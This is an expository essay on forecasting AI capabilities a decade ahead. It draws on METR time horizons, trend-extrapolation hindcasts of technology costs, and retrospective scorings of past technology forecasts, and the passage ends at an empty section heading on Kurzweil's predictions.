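# Can the growth of AI capabilities be forecast ten years ahead?

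## What a ten-year forecast of AI capabilities has to predict

Forecasting AI capabilities means predicting which kinds of task AI systems will be able to do, how well and how reliably, and by what date. Policymakers, investors and people choosing a career rely on such forecasts. Interest in them has grown because several measures of AI performance have risen for years along what look like exponential curves. The best known is the *time horizon*, which is estimated by the research organisation METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research). A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

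Most forecasts of AI capabilities reach only a few years ahead, and even these cover a wide range of outcomes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review that the British government publishes, treats four scenarios for 2030 as plausible. They range from capabilities that hardly change after 2025 to systems that match or surpass people at cognitive tasks. A forecast made now with a ten-year *forecast span* (the time between making a forecast and the date it is about) has to reach 2036.

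### Exponential and sigmoid curves

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor over equal periods. Suppose an AI system can finish tasks that take a person one minute, and that this length doubles every year. The length reaches 4 minutes after two years, 32 minutes after five, and 1,024 minutes, or about 17 hours, after ten. The yearly gain grows from one minute in the first year to 512 minutes in the tenth, although the doubling time stays at one year.

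On an ordinary chart this curve lies almost flat and then shoots up. On a logarithmic scale equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 512 to 1,024, and the points fall on a straight line. In symbols, if $h_0$ is the starting value and $T$ the doubling time, then

$$h(t) = h_0 \cdot 2^{t/T}, \qquad \log h(t) = \log h_0 + \frac{\log 2}{T}\,t,$$

and the second expression is a straight line in $t$ with slope $\log 2 / T$. Forecasters who extrapolate an exponential trend fit that line and extend it.

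A modest disagreement about the growth rate leads to very different ten-year forecasts. A quantity that doubles every seven months grows about 145,000-fold in a decade, and one that doubles every four months grows about a billion-fold. Both rates are in current use. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that the length of coding, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that AI models can complete doubled every seven months before 2024 and has doubled every four months since.

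A *sigmoid* is an S-shaped curve. It starts almost exponentially, is steepest at its inflection point and then levels off towards a ceiling. The usual formula is

$$S(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}},$$

where $K$ is the ceiling, $k$ sets the speed, and $t_0$ is the date of the inflection point, at which the curve has reached half its ceiling. Long before $t_0$ the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 beside it hardly counts. Drop the 1, and what remains is $K e^{k(t-t_0)}$, an ordinary exponential. The table sets the yearly doubling from above beside a sigmoid with the same early growth, a ceiling of 1,024 and an inflection point in year 10.

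| Year | Exponential | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 512 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 819 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 993 |

In year 5 the curves differ by 3%, which is much smaller than the noise in present measurements of AI, so an observer who has only the numbers cannot tell which curve they belong to. Ten years later the curves differ by a factor of 33.

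Knowing the mechanism behind a trend can help to forecast it. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the example of an epidemic: cases multiply while nearly everyone can still be infected and slow down as uninfected people run out, so anyone who knows the size of the population can roughly estimate the ceiling. His other example is the airspeed record. Propellers, turbojets and later engines each improved, hit a limit and gave way to a successor, until the record stopped at about 3,500 km/h. A series of overlapping sigmoids can look like one exponential as long as new ones keep arriving. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) proves a version of this. If overall capability is the product of several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points, it grows exponentially at first, then at a falling rate as the components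 flatten one by one, and levels off after the last inflection point.

### Four things a forecast may be about

The United States employed close to 1.6 million accountants in 2024, according to *APEX-Accounting* (2026), which introduces a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) that the companies Mercor and Ramp built for accounting work. A forecast about AI that could do an accountant's whole job might predict a single measured quantity, an average over many tasks, the arrival of a named set of capabilities, or the use of the technology in the world. It can be right about any one of these and still give the accountant little information about the rest.

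An accurate forecast of a single measure, such as the time horizon, may not predict how well AI will do other work. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique of METR's chart, describes the time horizon as a measure of capability at software tasks, tied to one particular suite of them. Someone could correctly forecast a time horizon of one working month by 2030 and still not know whether AI will be able to close a company's books at the end of the month, because progress on software need not carry over to accounting. A time horizon also usually refers to a 50% success rate, which is too low for bookkeeping. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges even 80% likely to be too low for autonomous use in many professions.

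An average over many tasks, such as an index that combines scores from many benchmarks, is usually steadier than its parts because the quirks of single tasks tend to cancel out. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026), which is not about AI progress, found that a composite outcome, such as an average of 11 signs of material hardship, was more predictable than a randomly chosen non-composite outcome 66% of the time. That is a fairly modest advantage over the 50% expected by chance. For AI models, *AI Cartography* (2026) argues that curves relating performance to model size can predict aggregate scores and still mislead about particular capabilities.

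An average score across occupations can hide failure in one of them, such as accounting. The public subset of GDPval, OpenAI's collection of tasks from many occupations, has 220 tasks. *APEX-Accounting* counts five for accountants and auditors, none of which tests day-to-day bookkeeping or the month-end close. An AI system could succeed at nearly 98% of that subset and still fail every accounting task in it.

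Doing an accountant's whole job requires several capabilities: bookkeeping, reconciling bank statements, preparing tax returns, chasing clients for missing papers, and noticing when a figure looks odd. Their *joint arrival* is the point at which all of them exist, so it happens when the last one arrives. If the separate arrival dates are $T_1, \dots, T_n$, the date for the whole job is $\max(T_1, \dots, T_n)$. Excellent forecasts for all but one of the capabilities therefore give only the earliest possible date for the whole job. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of audit tasks, illustrates the difference between doing parts of a job and doing all of it. AI agents helped complete its tasks considerably faster than auditors did, but the paper concludes that professional oversight remains necessary. The tasks also leave out the weeks that auditors spend requesting information from several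 parties.

A forecaster also has to choose the right capabilities to predict, which is hard ten years ahead. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) reproduces a table from a 2016 article by the AI researcher Andrew Ng on what AI could and could not do at the time. The table omits question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics, the capabilities that seemed important by 2025. A forecaster in 2016 who correctly predicted when AI would be able to do everything in the table would still have missed most of what came to matter.

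AI's use in the world is also separate from its capabilities, because a technology's *diffusion* among its users can lag far behind its improvement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, distinguishes when a capability first exists from when it is deployed and when it measurably affects society. The report points out that a researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that does most economically valuable work at human level) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be correct. An AI accountant could likewise exist for years before regulators and clients accept its work. In health care, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates a further wait of three to five years for many systems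 that already match human diagnostic accuracy in research settings.

Wide adoption of AI in a profession would also show that the tools pay for themselves, but not that AI can do the whole job. Accounting firms could use AI widely for parts of the work, and employ far fewer accountants as a result, even if no system could do all of it.

### How to score a forecast

Nobody can score the forecast "AI will soon do accountants' work." It has no date, so whoever made it can always say it will still come true. It also has no *resolution rule*, meaning a test fixed in advance that settles whether the event has happened. Two people could therefore look at the same AI system in 2036 and disagree about whether the forecast came true.

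A testable version of the forecast might be that, by 31 December 2036, an AI system with access to the records and mailbox of a 50-person company will have closed the company's books for twelve months in a row without human correction, and an outside auditor will have accepted the accounts. This version is more precise but also narrower, since a system could pass the test and be useless in a tax dispute. Sarma and colleagues see the same problem in questions about AGI on forecasting platforms. These questions need concrete criteria, which are easier to meet than the broad idea of AGI, so the resulting dates are probably too early for AGI in the broad sense.

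Many forecasts state a probability. A forecaster is *calibrated* if, among all the events to which she gives 70%, about 70% happen. One event is very little evidence of calibration, so judging it fairly takes dozens of resolved forecasts. A common way to score forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question always scores 0.25, so a competent forecaster should average below that.

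To forecast a quantity, a forecaster can give a *prediction interval*, a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability. A calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals contain the outcome about eight times in ten. Width also matters, because an interval from 0% to 100% on a benchmark is useless even though it always contains the score.

In August 2025, an 80,000 Hours article predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI systems had saturated the benchmark by September 2026, so the forecast was much too low. But it gave no interval, so readers cannot tell whether the author thought saturation in 2026 had a one-in-five chance or a one-in-a-thousand chance, which would have been a much worse mistake.

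Scoring a ten-year forecast takes ten years, so researchers also use *hindcasts*. They pick a past date, give a forecasting method only the data available up to then, and compare its forecast with what happened. Repeating this over many starting dates and technologies shows how the typical error grows with the forecast span, and researchers can use those errors to set the width of prediction intervals for new forecasts. A hindcast is a weaker test than a real forecast in one respect, because whoever designs the method already knows what happened and may unintentionally pick a method that fits it.

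A hindcast also needs a long record. METR's series starts with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in February 2019, so nobody can run a ten-year hindcast on it before 2029, and even then the hindcast would have only one data point to start from. Direct evidence about ten-year extrapolation has to come from older technologies. A close fit to existing data is not a substitute for that evidence, because a curve can pass near every point used to fit it and miss the next one badly. Ge and colleagues concede that they judged their curves on the same data they fitted, and note that METR's analysis has the same weakness.

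### Three positions on the AI trend

Alexander, at Astral Codex Ten, argues that trends continue until there is a specific reason for them to stop. In his view, anyone who says that AI will never reach some level should have a model of what will stop it. Without one, they should expect the trend to continue, on average, for about as long as it has already lasted. 80,000 Hours also extends current trends, but says that investment in computing power and research cannot keep growing at present rates much beyond 2030.

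Ge and colleagues at the Wharton School argue that METR's data support a levelling-off about as well as continued exponential growth. They fit a sigmoid to the data and put its inflection point in June 2025. They present this curve as an alternative to exponential growth, which they still consider plausible.

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic argue that the general performance of models improves predictably with scale, while specific capabilities can appear abruptly, much as seasonal averages are easier to predict than daily weather. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) compares paying for a larger model to buying "a mystery box", since the laboratory is confident of getting something valuable but can't say what. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats the claim but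 adds that researchers disagree about how unpredictable the jumps are. The claim is compatible with both Alexander's and the Wharton group's views of where the overall trend is heading.

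## Extrapolation tested on past technology costs

In 1965 Gordon Moore, the head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, published a ten-year extrapolation of the number of components on the integrated circuit with the lowest cost per component. He had five data points, from 1959 to 1964, and according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew a line through them that implied a doubling every year. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) extended the line to 65,000 components in 1975. Moore called the longer-term rate "a bit more uncertain" but saw no reason for it to change much for at least ten years (quoted in WikiChip).

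Moore was nearly right. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* reports that the number doubled nine times in those ten years, so it grew about 500-fold instead of the roughly 1,000-fold he had forecast. The Computer History Museum's *Moore's Law* reports that in 1975 he revised his forecast, expecting density to double every two years. If he had kept to yearly doubling, his forecast for 1985 would have been 32 times higher than the revised one.

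One success is weak evidence for extrapolation. Moore's forecast became famous because it came true, while failed forecasts based on as few as five data points are mostly forgotten. Chip engineers also adopted his timetable as a goal, which may have helped later versions of the forecast come true. A fair test of extrapolation needs many technologies, including obscure ones.

### Cost as a random walk with drift

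*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) tests extrapolation on the past costs of technologies as varied as transistors, beer and industrial chemicals. It first compares coal, nuclear and solar power. The price of coal fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years with no long-term trend. Nuclear electricity became two or three times more expensive. The price of solar modules fell from about $1,910 per watt in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. A sceptic could reasonably ask why solar should keep getting cheaper and the price of coal should stay flat.

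They gathered 66 cost series and kept the 53 that showed statistically significant improvement. They then modelled every one of them in the same way. Let $y_t$ be the logarithm of a technology's cost in year $t$. Then

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t,$$

so this year's log cost is last year's, plus a constant *drift* $\mu$, plus random noise $n_t$. The drift is negative if the technology is getting cheaper, and a drift of −0.10 means a fall of about 9.5% in a typical year. The standard deviation of the noise, $K$, is the technology's *volatility*. Statisticians call this model a random walk with drift.

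To forecast the cost $\tau$ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond add $\tau$ times the estimated drift to the latest value. They estimate the drift as the average of the last $m$ yearly changes, which depends only on the first and last costs in the window because the intermediate values cancel out.

Fitting a straight line to log costs resembles using a random walk, but the two methods treat shocks differently. Suppose a shortage of raw material raises the price of solar modules by 20% this year. A forecaster using the fitted line expects the price to return to it, while one using a random walk treats the increase as permanent and forecasts from the higher price. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk was more accurate on average, especially over short periods.

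### How the errors grow

Farmer and Lafond tested the model by hindcasting. For each technology and each possible past year, they estimated the drift and volatility from the six years of data up to that year (five yearly changes), then forecast every later year in the series up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts to compare with the actual costs.

If the yearly shocks are independent, theory gives the expected squared error of the log forecast as

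$$E[\mathcal{E}^2] = K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right).$$

The first term comes from unforeseeable shocks. Each future year adds an independent shock with variance $K^2$, so ten years contribute $10K^2$. The second term comes from error in the estimated drift, which is an average of $m$ noisy changes and so has a variance of $K^2/m$. The same drift error recurs in every year of the forecast, so the total error from drift grows in proportion to the span $\tau$, and its square in proportion to $\tau^2$.

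The table gives both terms in units of $K^2$ for a forecaster with five yearly changes and for one with 33, the number available for solar modules.

| Forecast span | Future shocks | Misjudged drift, 5 changes | Misjudged drift, 33 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| 5 years | 5 | 5 | 0.8 |
| 10 years | 10 | 20 | 3 |
| 20 years | 20 | 80 | 12 |

Future surprises and a misjudged trend contribute equally to forecast error when the forecast covers as many years as the record. Over longer spans, the misjudged trend contributes more, so it accounts for most of the error in a ten-year forecast based on less than ten years of data.

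The errors grew with the span roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute the gap to correlation between the shocks, meaning that a year in which costs fall unusually fast tends to be followed by another. Correlated shocks of this kind cancel out less than independent ones would. They modeled this by letting each year's noise include a fraction $\theta$ of the previous year's shock, and $\theta = 0.63$ matched the errors well at nearly every span.

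The $\theta$ value of 0.63 deserves some suspicion, because they chose it to fit the errors that the model was supposed to predict. Their estimates of $\theta$ from the individual series had a weighted average of only 0.25. To test the lower value, they simulated the whole data set 10,000 times and compared the simulated errors with the real ones. The test rejected 0.25 and accepted 0.63. It is still impressive that one adjusted number could match the errors over 20 forecast spans at once. But a past forecaster who had only the cost series, and no record of earlier forecast errors, would have made the prediction intervals too narrow.

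The hindcasts are fairly encouraging about extrapolating trends. Forecasts improved as Farmer and Lafond lengthened the window of past data from 4 yearly changes to 16, as expected if drifts are roughly constant. Some of the series contain structural breaks, and the forecast errors already include their effects. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant bias. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although few series are long enough to test such spans.

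Few of the 6,391 forecasts span ten years. The lengths of the series imply that only 26 of the 53 technologies have enough data for even one ten-year forecast, and that together they supply 278. Of these, 64 are forecasts of the price of milk in the United States, which has the longest series. Milk accounts for about a fifth of the forecasts at all spans. Farmer and Lafond found that weighting every technology equally does not change the results qualitatively, and that dropping a random half of the technologies leaves the pattern of error growth intact. But many of the 278 forecasts overlap, so they amount to far fewer than 278 independent tests.

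The faster a technology improved, the less steady its progress was. Farmer and Lafond fitted the relation

$$K = 0.02 + 0.76\,|\mu|,$$

which accounts for 87% of the variation in volatility between technologies. Milk had a drift of −0.02 and a volatility of 0.02. DNA sequencing, the fastest technology in the collection, had a drift of −0.84 and a volatility of 0.83. They knew of no reason to expect this in advance, and suggest that risk and return may trade off in technology as they do in investment.

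Moore had a good method and, judging by these results, probably some luck as well. The cost of transistors had a volatility of 0.24. If component counts were about as volatile, a ten-year forecast from five yearly changes would have a standard error of 1.7 on the log scale, or a factor of about 5.5 in either direction. Moore's forecast was off by a factor of two.

### Solar modules from 2013 to 2023

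Farmer and Lafond used the method to forecast solar module prices from 2013 onwards, and their parameters give a complete ten-year forecast. The starting price is $0.82 per watt, the drift is −0.10, the volatility is 0.15, and there are 33 past yearly changes. Over ten years the drift adds up to −1, so the median forecast for 2023 is

$$0.82 \times e^{-1} \approx 0.30 \text{ dollars per watt.}$$

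For the spread, let $B$ stand for the bracket in the earlier formula, $\tau + \tau^2/m$, which is about 13.0 here. When the noise is correlated, Farmer and Lafond's formula, slightly rearranged, replaces $B$ with

$$\frac{(1+\theta)^2 B - 2\theta\,(1 + B/m)}{1+\theta^2}.$$

With $\theta = 0.63$, the numerator is about 32.9, and dividing by $1 + \theta^2$ gives 23.5. Multiplying the square root of 23.5 by the volatility of 0.15 gives a standard deviation of about 0.73 on the log scale. Two standard deviations are a factor of 4.3 in either direction, so the 95% prediction interval runs from about \$0.07 to \$1.29 per watt in 2013 dollars. With independent shocks, it would run from \$0.10 to \$0.89.

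Although prices had fallen by about 10% a year on average for 33 years, the model implied a chance of about 8% that they would be higher in 2023 than in 2013. The interval is hard to refute because it is so wide that the price could have fallen by 90% or risen by half without leaving it. A single outcome inside the interval would therefore be weaker support for the method than its record across many technologies.

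The same parameters show how uncertain a date can be even when the trend is well established. Farmer and Lafond imagine a rival technology that costs a third as much as solar in 2013 and does not improve on average. In the median forecast, solar becomes cheaper than the rival after about 11 years, in 2024. If the rival's price stayed exactly constant, the chance that solar would be cheaper would be about 10% after five years, 45% after ten and 72% after 17. The 2024 date is therefore the middle of a very wide distribution. People who forecast when AI will become cheaper than human labour at some task face the same problem, even if they have no doubts about the trend.

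### Progress with time or with production

Moore's law, in the general sense that Farmer and Lafond use, is the claim that costs fall exponentially with time. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed that they fall with experience instead, with each doubling of cumulative production cutting the unit cost by a fixed percentage (*Wright's law*). If Wright's law holds, a government can make solar power cheaper by buying more of it, whereas under Moore's law the price falls at the same rate however much anyone buys.

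In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested how well Wright's law, Moore's law and four other laws predicted later costs from earlier data. They used 62 technologies with records of 10 to 39 years. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. A law that combined the two fitted past data well, but its errors on new data were so large and erratic that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

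Moore's and Wright's laws performed alike because production had grown exponentially too. If cost falls as $e^{-at}$ and cumulative production $x$ grows as $e^{gt}$, then $t = (\log x)/g$, up to a constant, and substituting this into the first expression gives

$$\text{cost} \propto x^{-a/g}.$$

This is Wright's law with exponent $a/g$. Nagy and colleagues estimated the exponent directly for each technology and found that it closely matched the ratio of the two growth rates. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law missed badly, the other usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

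The data on past technology costs cannot show what happens to costs when production stops growing exponentially, because they include too few such cases. AI forecasters have a similar problem. Computing power and investment have grown along with AI performance, so the trend in performance over time gives little indication of what would happen if growth in computing power and investment slowed, as 80,000 Hours expects after about 2030.

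In the tests by Nagy and colleagues, forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. The choice of law can still matter, particularly for young technologies. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of the electrolysers that make hydrogen from water, found that reasonable models can give materially different cost forecasts even with the same learning rate. The models differ in whether they assume that experience with one design, or in one region, lowers costs in another.

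### Extrapolation against expert judgement

Experts might be expected to forecast costs better than a formula that uses only past prices, because they also know things like which factories are under construction and which materials are running short. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested this on six energy technologies. It took forecasts that experts had given in structured interviews and surveys, generated others with versions of Moore's and Wright's laws, and scored both against actual costs in 2019. The longest forecasts covered ten years.

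The formulas did better overall. Their ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. CMCC, an Italian climate research centre, says in its summary of the study, *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, that the formulas' medians were also closer for five of the six technologies. The experts may have done worse partly because they were overconfident. When Meng and colleagues compared forecasts for 2030, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models'. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) describes the same weakness in earlier reviews, where outcomes too often fell outside the experts' ranges.

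Experts have both overestimated and underestimated future technology costs. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts about electric trucks, which pointed to battery packs at around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Pack prices reached that level in 2024. Farmer and Lafond mention that forecasts of nuclear costs in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

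Experts may do better when asked about a technology itself than about its future cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much each installation must differ from the last. Researchers then use data from older technologies to convert the ratings into learning rates. When they tested the method on wind and two kinds of solar power, the projected ranges largely overlapped actual costs.

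For five of the six technologies, both the formulas and the experts forecast higher costs for 2019 than actually occurred. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause is a change across the whole energy sector, driven by widespread policies and by social and market forces. They caution that six related technologies in one period are too few to show that formulas beat experts in general. If one such change caused all five misses, they are closer to one failure than to five independent ones, and a forecast interval calibrated on unrelated technologies would not account for the risk of such a shared failure.

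Meng and colleagues found that progress was faster than forecast over periods of up to ten years, while Farmer and Lafond found that it was slightly slower than forecast over periods longer than 11 years. The studies used different samples and time spans, so their results do not contradict each other. Together they give little support to any general rule that extrapolation underestimates or overestimates progress.

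### Applying the cost results to AI

There is a decent argument for treating AI like the other technologies in this collection. One simple model, with drift and volatility fitted to each technology, describes DRAM chips and polystyrene about equally well. Nagy and colleagues conclude that information technologies differ from others in how fast they improve but not in the form of the improvement. This similarity lends some support to Scott Alexander's view of trends, since many other technologies followed their trends closely enough for forecasts to be useful.

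But the collection favours trends that lasted. Farmer and Lafond chose series mainly because data were available, and the series that Nagy and colleagues used needed at least ten unbroken years of both costs and production, which ruled out technologies abandoned sooner. Farmer and Lafond also dropped the 13 series without significant improvement, including nuclear electricity. They judged improvement on the complete series, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. The hindcasts therefore measure how well extrapolation works for technologies that went on to improve, and forecasters do not yet know whether AI will be one of them over the next ten years.

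AI has also improved much faster than nearly everything in the collection. A time horizon that doubles every seven months, the slower of the two rates in current use, has an upward drift of 1.19 a year, faster than even DNA sequencing. Of the 53 technologies, 48 had drifts of −0.12 or slower. The other five are transistors, DRAM, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. The last two have records too short for even one ten-year hindcast from six years of data, so all the evidence about fast technologies over ten years comes from three kinds of computer hardware.

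The link between speed and volatility makes this a large problem for prediction intervals. Suppose time horizons rise the way these costs fall, and a forecaster has seven yearly changes to work from, about the length of METR's record. With a doubling time of seven months, the median forecast is 145,000-fold growth over ten years, the same as simple compounding gives. Extending Farmer and Lafond's linear relation between speed and volatility gives a volatility of 0.92, and the two-standard-deviation interval then runs from no growth to about 23-billion-fold. The curved relation they fitted to the same technologies gives a volatility of 0.57 and an interval from 84-fold to about 250-million-fold.

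Both intervals extrapolate a relation beyond the data that support it, and AI growth may prove steadier than the relation implies, so neither is a serious forecast of AI. Still, even the narrower interval spans a factor of about three million. A ten-year forecast of rapid growth can be enormously wrong unless the growth is unusually regular, and seven years is a short time to establish that regularity.

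Extrapolation also requires a unit of measurement that means the same thing over time. A watt of solar capacity was the same in 2013 as in 1980, but many products in the collection lack such a unit. Farmer and Lafond give the example of television sets, which improved greatly while the data counted only their price, and they expect that better units would make the forecasts more accurate. AI capabilities are harder to measure consistently, because a time horizon depends on the tasks in the test suite and a benchmark stops measuring progress once systems score close to 100%.

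Even a perfect unit would measure only one dimension of a technology. Nagy and colleagues point out that a computer has a speed, a storage capacity, a size and a cost, and that no single number captures its performance. They used cost because it let them compare many technologies. A forecaster in 1975 who predicted the exact cost of a transistor in 1985 would have known roughly what a given amount of computing would cost by then, but would still have had to guess which programs people would have written and which of them would work.

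## Large collections of past predictions, scored

Cost records show only how well people could have forecast one number. To find out how well people foresaw what new machines would do, researchers have extracted predictions from old books and reports and checked which ones came true.

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely before the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts from industry and universities rate each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better, and about 45% of the forecasts met that standard. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts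 from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes the procedure.

About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about half in each of the other eight fields. The forecasts the panel rated highest included cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business, while those it rated lowest included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Albright thinks the computing forecasts did well because computers were already becoming cheaper and more capable in 1967 and continued to do so.

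That is good news for people who forecast AI from trends in computing, but the most successful forecasts stayed close to the trend. Predicting that businesses will use computers everywhere once they become far cheaper requires less extrapolation than predicting that a computer will understand a contract.

Kahn and Wiener also seem to have been badly overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90–95 of the 100 innovations to happen, though he concedes that the passage is ambiguous. If they gave each innovation a probability of 92.5% and 45% came true, their average Brier score would be 0.47, worse than the 0.25 they would get by answering 50% every time.

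Older predictions fared about the same. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared predictions by Americans with what happened and found that less than half had come true or were coming true. Technical expertise helped very little. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, which is a reason to expect forecasts of AI's consequences to be less accurate than forecasts of its capabilities.

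### Whether an event happens, and when

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) considers both whether predicted events happened and when. It counts a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast span on either side of the predicted year. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

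Quantitative methods, such as fitted trends, were the most accurate, but expert judgement produced the most forecasts whose events happened at all. Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are best at predicting whether an event will occur and quantitative methods at predicting when. Accuracy also fell as the forecast span grew. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) gives the study's success rates as 38–39% for spans of up to ten years and 14% for longer ones.

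The grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy then commissioned a follow-up on forecasts spanning ten years or more. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents, mostly by governments and international bodies, on subjects from population to space technology. Researchers could establish the outcomes of 435. Mullins dropped 12 failures with extreme errors and analysed the remaining 423, again using the 30% rule. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

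| Method | Forecasts | Event happened | Happened on time | Average error, if it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 78 | 67% | 49% | 5.4 years |
| Qualitative trends | 36 | 69% | 42% | 7.3 years |
| Models | 107 | 59% | 38% | 5.0 years |
| Games and scenarios | 128 | 50% | 31% | 6.7 years |
| Expert opinion | 58 | 33% | 17% | 10.1 years |

Experts did worst at both tasks here, so these results don't support a division of labour between experts and formulas. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND Corporation report, and all the qualitative trends came from one NASA document, so the comparison between methods is largely a comparison between documents. The RAND report was also odd in that it predicted, for example, that soldiers would have a light rocket-type weapon by 1984, although the bazooka, which seems to fit that description, dates from 1942.

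Mullins found that the success rate did not decline with the forecast span. It was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11–20 years and 37% beyond that. Technology forecasts alone also succeeded 37% of the time, so the wider range of subjects doesn't explain why the success rate was higher than the 14% in the earlier study. Long forecasts may still have been less precise than short ones, because the 30% rule allows an error of three years on a ten-year forecast and nine years on a thirty-year forecast. The success rate would stay constant if errors in years grew in proportion to the span.

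Only 236 of the 423 forecasts have a date on which the predicted event happened. About as many of these events came earlier than predicted as later. This doesn't show that the forecasts were unbiased, because most of the others predicted events that had not happened by the time of the study, and these aren't counted as late. Forecasters who are far too optimistic about one technology in three could look unbiased by this measure.

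### How well would a guess do?

Mullins also estimated how often a random guess would succeed. Suppose a guesser picks a span between 1 and 36 years, and the event is equally likely to happen in any year of a 59-year period. The average span is 18.5 years, so the 30% rule gives an average window of about 11 years, or 19% of the period. Mullins's more detailed calculation gives 21%.

Trends, models and scenarios clearly beat that figure. Mullins concludes that expert opinion did too, although the experts succeeded only 17% of the time. With 58 forecasts, the statistical test could not establish that the experts did significantly worse than guessing, but this does not show that they did better.

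Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, does not find the 21% baseline convincing either. In Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, he objects that Mullins treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. A 1975 forecast correctly described the antennas that three deep-space stations would have in 1985, but the description was already correct in 1972, so Mullins scored the forecast as a failure with an error of 13 years. Another forecast correctly said that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000. It doesn't give a date for an event, so it can't be compared with random guesses of a date. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the study.

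### Military technology in 2020

Kott and Perconti, both at the US Army Research Laboratory, got a much more favourable result from forecasts made in the 1990s about warfare in 2020. They took 81 statements from five sources, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a war novel. Ten senior Army scientists scored the statements on a scale from 0 to 1. A statement counted as entirely true if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had a tested prototype, a product on sale or a system in at least experimental use. The average score was 0.76.

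Much of the gap between Kott and Perconti's 0.76 and Fye and colleagues' 14% probably comes from their different scoring rules. Suppose someone predicted in 1995 that scout robots would exist in 2020, and they appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would give the forecast full marks because the robots existed by the deadline. The forecast would fail under the 30% rule because the robots came 15 years early and the rule allows an error of only seven and a half years.

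The choice of statements also affects the average. Kott and Perconti left out statements too vague to assess, which is reasonable but removes a common kind of bad forecast. Their list also includes one claim that an electromagnetic gun would operate on an aerial gunship and another that no ground or air platform would have such guns, so one of the two was almost bound to be right.

Statements about information technology, such as sensors, cyber warfare and command systems, averaged 0.87, while those about physical technology, such as vehicles, armour and guns, averaged 0.65. Albright had found a similar difference, and Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others. Three collections now show this pattern, but nobody has explained it properly. Steady trends may have made computing easier to forecast, as Albright thinks. Forecasters may also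 have made safer claims about computing than about lasers and hibernation. None of the three studies measured how likely each claim had seemed to informed people at the time, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

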